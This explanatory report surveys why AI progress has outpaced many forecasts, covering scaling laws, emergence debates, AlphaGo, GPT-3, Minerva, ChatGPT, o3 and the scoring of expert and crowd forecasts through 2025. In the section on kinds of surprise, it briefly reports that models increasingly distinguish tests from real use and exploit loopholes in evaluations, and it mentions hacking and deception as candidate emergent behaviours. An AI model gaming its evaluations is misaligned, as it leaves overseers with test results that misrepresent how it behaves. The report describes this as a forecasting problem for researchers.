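# Why AI progress keeps surprising forecasters, and how forecasts can allow for it

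## What does it mean to expect surprises from AI?

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what future AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Governments, companies and researchers plan around these estimates, which have often been wrong. Many forecasters now expect AI to keep producing surprises. They think a model's abilities can't be predicted from its size alone, and that new abilities can also come from training on several kinds of data and from using the model as an agent (a system that works on a task over many steps). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, supports part of this view, stating that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably".

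### Training, loss and scaling laws

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random. In pre-training, the first stage, developers feed the network a vast collection of text, often with images and sound. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Post-training refines the model further, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for outcomes such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

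CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that programmers specify how an AI network learns, and developers test for abilities only after training. Because nobody programs the abilities directly, a finished model can have one that nobody has tested for or knows about.

Developers judge pre-training by the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text held back from training. To calculate it, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69 on that token, and one that gave it a probability of one hundredth scores 4.6.

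Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10²² operations.

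Kaplan's team, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grew. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute, though the same form works for data or model size. L∞ is a floor that the loss can't go below with any amount of compute, because nobody can predict a writer's next word with certainty. A is a positive constant that researchers fit to the data. The small exponent α sets how fast the loss approaches the floor. In the 2020 fit, which had no floor term, the exponent for well-allocated compute was about 0.05. With that exponent, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

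A scaling law is fitted to a limited range of data, and researchers have already revised one. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Kaplan's team left out the parameters that handle vocabulary and word position, while the later team that trained the Chinchilla model counted every parameter. The general finding that loss falls smoothly with scale still held after the revision.

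Researchers measure what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, because a user cannot tell this from the loss. The argument about surprise is largely about how weakly the loss predicts benchmark scores and abilities outside any benchmark.

### More is different

The idea that growth in quantity can bring a change in kind is much older than language models. AI researchers usually trace it to *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys a few fundamental laws, but he denied that this means anyone can reconstruct the world from those laws.

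His simplest case is a series of molecules governed by laws that treat left and right alike. Ammonia is a small pyramid, with one nitrogen atom above three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen slips through to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second, so over time the molecule favours neither side. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy, turns over at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, turning over at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, never turns over. Its permanent handedness is a new property that matters to chemists, even though the same laws govern the whole series.

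Anderson's remark about superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, matters more for forecasting. Physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain superconductivity for 30 years before they explained it. They could also observe it throughout that time, whereas forecasters have to predict phenomena they haven't yet seen.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the argument to AI in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* in October 2021. He defined emergence as a qualitative change in behaviour that comes from varying a quantity. His examples included few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a new task from a handful of examples in its instructions, and arithmetic, which appeared in OpenAI's GPT-3 models over a thirtyfold increase in size. He expected new behaviours to emerge routinely, some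 of them suddenly, and named hacking and deception as candidates. He estimated that a new capability took between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to respond.

In January 2022 Steinhardt added cases from the history of the field. A gigabyte of storage cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars. Machines could learn from large collections of examples only once storage was cheap. IBM, for instance, published its first statistical translation model in 1988, nearly forty years after the mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed the idea. Later, faster chips made deep neural networks practical, and these overtook simpler methods that had beaten them at small scale. His next case was few-shot learning, and his last was "grokking", in which a small network learns its training examples after 1,000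 steps but fails nearly all new ones until, after about 100,000 steps, it begins to solve those too.

Steinhardt dated these shifts to around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021 and inferred that trends would break more and more often. If he is right, forecasts that only extend existing trends will become less reliable. Steinhardt later proposed supplementing trend extrapolation with thought experiments.

Four cases are weak evidence that qualitative changes in AI are becoming more frequent, and Steinhardt conceded that selection and recency had probably shaped his list. The cases also differ in kind. Cheap storage and fast chips changed which methods researchers found practical, over a decade or more, whereas few-shot learning is an ability of trained networks. He put as much weight on a comparison with other sciences, especially biology, where qualitative changes are very common. For example, long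 strands of DNA can encode a genome, which small molecules cannot do. The comparison makes qualitative change a reasonable default expectation for AI, but it doesn't show when the next change will come, and a list of cases where an increase in quantity brought a qualitative change leaves out all the cases where it didn't.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, put the claim in the form people now usually discuss. It argues that developers can predict a large model's loss but not its specific abilities, and compares this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

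Loss is an average over many kinds of text. Suppose arithmetic problems make up one millionth of that text, and a model goes from hopeless to competent at them, so that its loss on those tokens drops by 3. The overall loss then drops by only 0.000003, too little to notice on a chart.

Ganguli and colleagues drew three examples from earlier work. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model did so 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark where guessing earns 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The success rate of some Google models that write programs rose from 6% to 13% when their size doubled, after hardly improving over the previous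 hundredfold increase in size.

These figures show that small models' scores gave little warning. They are weaker evidence of a sudden jump, because the largest GPT-3 model is more than thirteen times the size of the 13-billion-parameter one, and the scores alone do not show how steeply the ability rose in between. The choice of scoring rule also matters, and researchers have argued about it since.

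The team also argues, without relying on jumps, that whole areas of competence may stay hidden until someone asks about them, because people can put any question to a language model. As an example, they tested a use they considered wrong for such models, predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Nobody had set out to build this ability, but accuracy rose with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm for the same purpose. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model also showed an unintended bias. It wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

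Ganguli and colleagues also argued that being able to predict a model's loss makes a large training run a safer investment, so companies build bigger models quickly even though they know little about what each one will be able to do.

### Two senses of emergence

Steinhardt, building on Anderson's essay, uses "emergence" for a qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase. The change may be slow. Steinhardt's examples outside AI include uranium, which starts a nuclear reaction once enough of it is close together, and the division of labour, which grows gradually with population.

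A narrower usage spread after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an emergent ability as one absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The paper added that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. This sudden, unforeseen kind of emergence is the one that has worried legislators and journalists.

Complexity scientists dislike the newer usage of "emergence". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that a physicist can describe water by the position and momentum of every molecule, or far more briefly by bulk properties such as mass and pressure. The shorter description is what Anderson meant by "different", and it doesn't require an abrupt change or a surprised observer. They would reserve the word for cases where researchers find new, compressed representations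 inside the network. The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, disagrees with them about the models. He holds that the models' abilities are emergent in the same way as other complex natural phenomena, because they arise from simple parts acting together and nobody can derive them from those parts in practice.

This disagreement is about what happens inside a network, and forecasters don't have to resolve it, because surprise depends on what people expect. Water freezes abruptly, but this surprises no one because everyone knows the temperature at which it happens. The ability to predict reoffending grew with model size, but it could still have surprised people because no one had been measuring it.

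### Four kinds of surprise

An expected ability can arrive early or late. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at the AI evaluation organisation METR, forecast the time horizon that AI would reach on software tasks by the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a stated probability, here 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that her median forecast was 24 hours, made when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she already considered her forecasts much too conservative, although the estimate's margin of error was 5.3 to 66 hours.

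AI can also develop an ability that nobody had thought to forecast. Few-shot learning is the standard example. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and it turned out that the model could also learn tasks from examples in its prompt.

Sometimes the surprise is a behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. This makes forecasts less reliable, because the test results that forecasters rely on may misrepresent how the model behaves elsewhere.

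Finally, the rate of progress can itself change. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In the accompanying post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed loss as a common yardstick for AI developers. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Although the new rate is based on less than a year of data from one company, it qualifies the claim that loss is the predictable part. A scaling law predicts loss from compute while the method stays much the same, but it doesn't predict when a given loss will be reached or whether methods will improve.

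### Putting numbers on surprise

A forecaster can state in advance how large an error would be unsurprising. Cotra gave a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. That range is a 60% prediction interval, meaning she expected a 60% chance that it would contain the true figure. She allowed a 40% chance of a miss, so a single miss would be weak evidence against her forecast.

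A forecaster is well calibrated if things given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and about 60% of the 60% intervals contain the outcome. Only a long record of forecasts can show this. If far more than 40% of outcomes fall outside the 60% intervals, the intervals were too narrow. If most of those misses lie on the same side, the central estimates were also consistently too high or too low.

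A forecaster who expects progress to outrun their median forecast should raise the median until they no longer expect this. They can still coherently expect some outcomes to fall above or below their intervals, as often as those intervals imply. They can also set aside some probability for events that no forecasting question covers. Calibration scores cannot cover those events, because nobody made a forecast to check.

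### Three suspected causes

Scaling, multimodality and agents are hypothesized sources of continued surprises, and evidence could count against each one. If scaling is a source, forecasts of specific abilities from smaller models should fail much more often than forecasts of loss. If forecasters could reliably predict task scores before training, the case for scaling as a source would be weaker.

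Multimodal models handle more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. Combining these kinds of data may produce abilities that a forecaster could not infer from progress on each kind alone. Researchers could test this by comparing models trained with similar compute on different mixtures of data.

Agents may surprise forecasters after the underlying model has been trained. Developers add scaffolding, software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure for working, and the model may then complete tasks that it fails when it has to answer in one go. Researchers can test this by keeping the model fixed and changing only the scaffolding.

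The list may be incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used, rather than from larger models alone. Another possible explanation is that forecasters were bad at predicting AI progress and may improve with practice. According to CSET, participants in forecasting contests run by Steinhardt badly underestimated progress in their 2021 forecasts and came much closer a year later.

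## Which advances up to 2024 surprised people, and what had they expected?

The best evidence of whether an advance surprised people comes from forecasts they recorded beforehand. For AlphaGo, there are only remarks by a few specialists and one or two extrapolations. For later advances, there are expert surveys and contests in which forecasters gave probabilities.

### AlphaGo, 2016

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid. The number of possible continuations is enormous, and strong players often can't explain why one position is better than another. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, a columnist recalled predicting that no program would beat the world champion until 2035. He had reasoned that programmers could not build experts' knowledge into a machine if the experts could not put it into words. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy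 Stone, also thought success was about a decade away.

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains that policy networks proposed moves, value networks estimated who was winning, and both guided a search through possible continuations. The team trained these networks on human experts' games and then on games the program played against itself, so nobody had to put expert judgement into words. David Fotland, who wrote another Go program, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one, although Lee had predicted that he would win by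 a landslide.

The day before that match, the AI policy researcher Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that the advance was less sudden than it looked. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was about one year off. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that Go would take five years at most. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on the question.

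He attributed much of the gap to resources. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. At one event in November 2014, Go programs ran on two-core laptops, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. AlphaGo's smallest version was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200 to over 3,000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional. On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, far more than earlier Go programs had. Forecasts that extended the progress of small teams with modest computers did not account for a project with these resources.

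### GPT-3, 2020

GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt was a different sort of surprise, because the best-known expert survey of the time had no question about it. In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), a review of the survey by the blogger Scott Alexander, reprints the list. The milestones included recognising a new kind of object after seeing a single labelled picture, and playing an unfamiliar game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes. None was about a language model learning a written task from its instructions, so the survey has no forecast to compare with what GPT-3 did.

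The effect also appeared in test scores. When researchers introduced the MMLU test in September 2020, most models did little better than guessing, but GPT-3 scored 44%.

### MATH and MMLU, 2022

In August 2021 Steinhardt commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters compete for money. They gave probability distributions for the best score any AI would achieve on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Another, MMLU, covers subjects from high-school to professional level. The third tests video recognition, and the fourth tests recognition of images altered to fool the model. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over four years and 60 to 70 participants.

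| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered images (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Two of the four results fell outside the 90% intervals because progress was faster than expected. Four questions are a small sample, though, and both misses came from better language models. Progress was slower than the central forecast on the altered-image benchmark, which measures robustness rather than raw ability.

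The MATH forecast missed by the widest margin. The best score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found even this pace startling. Then a Google model called Minerva scored 50.3%, nearly reaching the 2025 forecast three years early. Google published the result on the day the question closed. Until then the record had been about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

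*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if that continued. Google took an existing language model, trained it further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical material, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts. The paper was broadly right that scale alone would not be enough, but forecasters did not expect the other improvements to come so soon. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, wrote in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* that he had underestimated how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models. He had also given too little weight to the record of earlier language benchmarks such as SuperGLUE, on which models had passed human performance in about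 a year and a half.

Low pay and awkward software don't explain the forecasters' miss on MATH. The average payout was only about $80 per benchmark, which may have discouraged effort, and Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. Lifland thought the limit might have mattered for MMLU, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have beaten his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which could choose any distribution. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

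Some forecasters did much better a year later. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, and he scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score, 86.4%, was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside the distribution they had forecast. Steinhardt also warned that experts who choose to publish forecasts are probably better at forecasting than those who don't.

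### ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 and 2023

In the summer of 2022 Grace repeated her survey of AI researchers with identically worded questions. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed. Alexander reports that judges credited ChatGPT with five of the survey's milestones. The researchers' median forecasts had put those milestones 5, 4, 5, 10 and 9 years away. For example, they had expected AI to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert in 2027, and to give good answers to questions without a definite answer in 2032.

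Some of the researchers' errors were future dates for milestones that AI had already reached. Grace had kept these milestones from the 2016 survey so that the two surveys would match. The program Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the typical respondent in 2022 expected AI to play at that level in 2027. Seeing an old achievement on the list may have made people doubt that they had understood the question. That can't explain the errors on the five ChatGPT milestones, which no AI had reached when the survey closed.

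GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper report on their blog, Planned Obsolescence, that its programming and reasoning surprised many researchers, even after they had seen ChatGPT. This evidence is anecdotal, but the researchers were well placed to judge. One of them, the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others.

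GPT-4 was also less surprising to people who knew about it before its release. In a comment on Steinhardt's review, one forecaster wrote that he had not taken part in the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Forecasters outside the laboratories had to guess that score, even though it already existed.

Cotra and Piper suspected that forecasters were also underestimating spending. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra expected a training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. A forecaster who misjudges the budget by a factor of ten will probably also misjudge the model's abilities, even with a perfect scaling law.

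### o3, December 2024

By late 2024 many people were asking whether AI scaling was "hitting a wall". In December OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The previous best score was about 2%. o3 also did far better than its predecessors on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

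A forecasting survey happened to be open when o3 was announced. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, some before the announcement and some after. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that the later forecasts were generally more bullish. This suggests that o3 was better than people had expected, but it doesn't show by how much. The early and late respondents were also different people, so their forecasts might have differed anyway.

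The gap probably arose in large part because much of the talk of a wall was about making models larger, whereas o3 improved through reinforcement learning and by using more computation when answering. A forecaster could have been right about the limits of larger models and still have failed to predict o3's gains.

### Were the experts wrong or about right?

Cotra and Piper conclude that language models surprised AI researchers, superforecasters and most other people in 2022 and 2023. Alexander, reviewing the 2016 survey of AI researchers, finds it hard to conclude anything about the experts other than "just right". By his 2023 grading, AI had reached six milestones earlier than the median forecast and six later. The researchers had predicted that AI would write a high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. They were wrong about only one thing they had been 90% sure of, that AI would by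 then have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

The two verdicts are compatible, mainly because they cover different questions. In Alexander's table, five of the six early milestones involve language, speech or code, such as transcribing accented speech and writing simple programs in Python. Most of the late ones involve games or physical work, such as folding laundry. Cotra and Piper see the same pattern in the 2016 survey. The errors cancel out when averaged over all 32 milestones, but the experts expected slower progress in language than actually occurred.

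The forecasts also covered different time spans, so a group could do well on the 2016 survey and badly on Steinhardt's questions. The 2016 respondents often gave dates five or ten years away with wide ranges, so AI could reach a milestone four years early and still be within the range. Steinhardt's forecasters had to predict a score less than a year ahead and gave narrow ranges.

There is no dispute about the 2022 survey. Alexander found that AI had reached nine milestones earlier than the survey's median forecasts and none later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. The order in which they expected AI to master the tasks also had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

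Alexander suspects that the profession did so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022 because many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty. The median shift in forecast dates between the two surveys was three years. It would have been zero if respondents had kept to the same dates, and six if they had simply repeated "six years away". Wording also had a large effect in 2016. The typical answer was 2061 when respondents were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2138 when they were asked about every occupation. People with firm views about the future would not differ by 77 years over a change of phrasing, so the good result of 2016 may have owed a lot to luck.

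The 2023 grading also left out most of the long-range forecasts, because a milestone with a distant forecast date could only count as a miss if AI had already reached it. The 2016 respondents had expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra describes a flurry of news about AI proving dozens of theorems. She found it ambiguous whether this settled her own question about getting a paper into such a journal, but the news makes 2066 look much too late.

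### Which kinds of forecast were too low?

A broader test comes from Metaculus, where the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress in 2019, with prizes. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each one, he calculated the percentile of the crowd's distribution at which the true value fell. These percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100 if forecasts are unbiased, but too many will be near the top if forecasters underestimate progress.

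Prieto found no overall bias in the crowd's forecasts, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, as they had in the 2016 survey. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing performance and in the number of AI papers. Its forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but not by enough to rule out chance.

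One reading is that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests, while its effects on the world lag behind. Prieto had doubts about this. Some of the computing questions tracked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

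The crowd was not very accurate either. About 70% of its forecasts beat one that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely, but its average score was well below the site's usual standard. When it was too optimistic, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. In July 2021, an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions on the site had found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected too much progress. The tendency to underestimate AI is therefore clearest for benchmarks, especially language-model benchmarks, and does not extend to every forecast about the field.

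### How often does technology jump?

Forecasts that fail this badly may suggest that progress itself jumped. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the history of technology, and describe their method in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and was improving by 2 units a year, an invention that takes it to 800 today adds 200 units. That gain would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took five, so the invention arrived 95 years early. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from an established trend.

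Researchers examined 38 trends, from the length of bridges to the temperature at which materials superconduct, and found only ten events that caused a large, robust jump. Nuclear weapons caused the most extreme jump in explosive power. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, but the average rate was one per trend every thousand years. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower.

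Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. The best chess programs improved steadily from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in labelling images, though that trend was only two years long. The method works poorly on a new benchmark such as MATH. The record on MATH had hardly moved in the year and a half before Minerva, so a straight line through it would put a score of 50% centuries away. But a gain of a few points over eighteen months does not establish a trend, so the jump could not count as robust.

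A forecast can also be wrong when progress follows the existing trend. Yamashita's extrapolation for Go was off by about a year, while people relying on intuition were off by a decade. Some of the researchers who thought ChatGPT's abilities were five or ten years away didn't know what AI could already do, so they could have been wrong even without a sudden jump in progress.

Progress sometimes looks sudden only because people are tracking the wrong quantity. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of crossing the Atlantic. Aircraft became faster year by year, but they did not affect the record for the crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they did so in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled at once. Intercontinental missiles caused a sudden jump in the speed of delivering a weapon in 1957, and Grace points out that someone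 following rocket speeds could have predicted it. The same may apply to AI when a skill improves for years but has to pass some threshold before it affects benchmark scores or becomes useful.

Grace also noticed that jumps and sharp changes in the rate of progress tend to occur together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change, and in fourteen of those, at least one coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, not a return to the old trend.

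### Hindsight and selection

AlphaGo, GPT-3, Minerva, ChatGPT and o3 are well known partly because they surprised people, so we can't use them to judge how often forecasts fail. Few people remember that AI researchers in 2016 expected programs to beat the best human StarCraft players by 2020. By Alexander's grading, that still hadn't happened in 2023. Brundage made a similar complaint about the claim that mastery of Go was a "decade away", which he said arguably came from "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls".

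Hindsight can also make an advance look more predictable than it was. Brundage praised Yamashita's extrapolation after AlphaGo had won, when it was easy to tell which old forecasts had been good. He acknowledged that progress in computer Go had slowed after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the extrapolation in 2015. Professional forecasters with money at stake did not foresee how well the recipe behind Minerva would work, although the recipe seems obvious now.

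The remedy is to score complete sets of forecasts, including the dull ones. Metaculus scored its forecasts on all its resolved AI questions and found that they clearly beat naive baselines. Alexander cites another analysis, of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site. The forecasts' advantage over a simple statistical rule was smaller for the 56 AI questions than for the whole set. That could mean that AI is harder to predict, or just that the site's questions about it are harder.

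The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades all its own predictions. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The report's team both picks the questions and does the grading, and the tally does not show whether AI moved faster or slower than they had predicted.

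## How did forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turn out?

By December 2026, researchers had scored several large sets of forecasts for 2025 and 2026. Most forecasters underestimated progress on tests of ability, and nearly all of them predicted advances in mathematics years or decades too late. Several leaders of AI companies and a widely read scenario called *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred.

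### The tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, weapons, climate technology and other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to close. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks or contests, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

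| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average the superforecasters gave these outcomes 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more.

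The experts' advantage didn't extend to the other subjects. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts may therefore have done better on AI only because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field, and AI was moving fast.

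Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The result is a good reason to start from the trend, but it doesn't show that either rule would have beaten the forecasters on the AI questions alone. A forecast of no change would have done badly on benchmarks where scores were climbing.

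The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school pupils, with six problems worth seven points each. Two well-known writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had given odds on the same event before the tournament began. Christiano tended to expect smoother progress than Yudkowsky, and they wanted a question they would forecast differently. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in early 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

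In July 2025, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for a gold medal (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026).

The two had agreed in advance how much this should count. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, which is a gain of one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the ratio of their probabilities would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, and he would have gained only about an eighth of a bit. Christiano added that it would be reasonable to adjust less, because neither had thought carefully about the question.

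Christiano thought the hardest Olympiad problems were very hard for machines, and he gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest one in any of the four years. He put gold higher because four solutions are sometimes enough to win it, and an AI would have four chances to get an easy set of problems. A commenter under the post guessed that most people working in deep learning would give gold more than 16%, which Christiano admitted made him uneasy. But the tournament's experts gave it 8.6%, close to his own figure.

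### The survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey, which was open when OpenAI announced o3, asked about the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI scored the participants' answers and found that they did much better than the tournament's participants.

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
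| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

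Two of the median forecasts for the five benchmarks were almost exactly right. One was 7 percentage points too high, and the other two were 13 and 20 points too low. Participants could also give 80% intervals, and just over three-quarters of these contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected with good calibration. But only 58% of the intervals for revenue contained the outcome.

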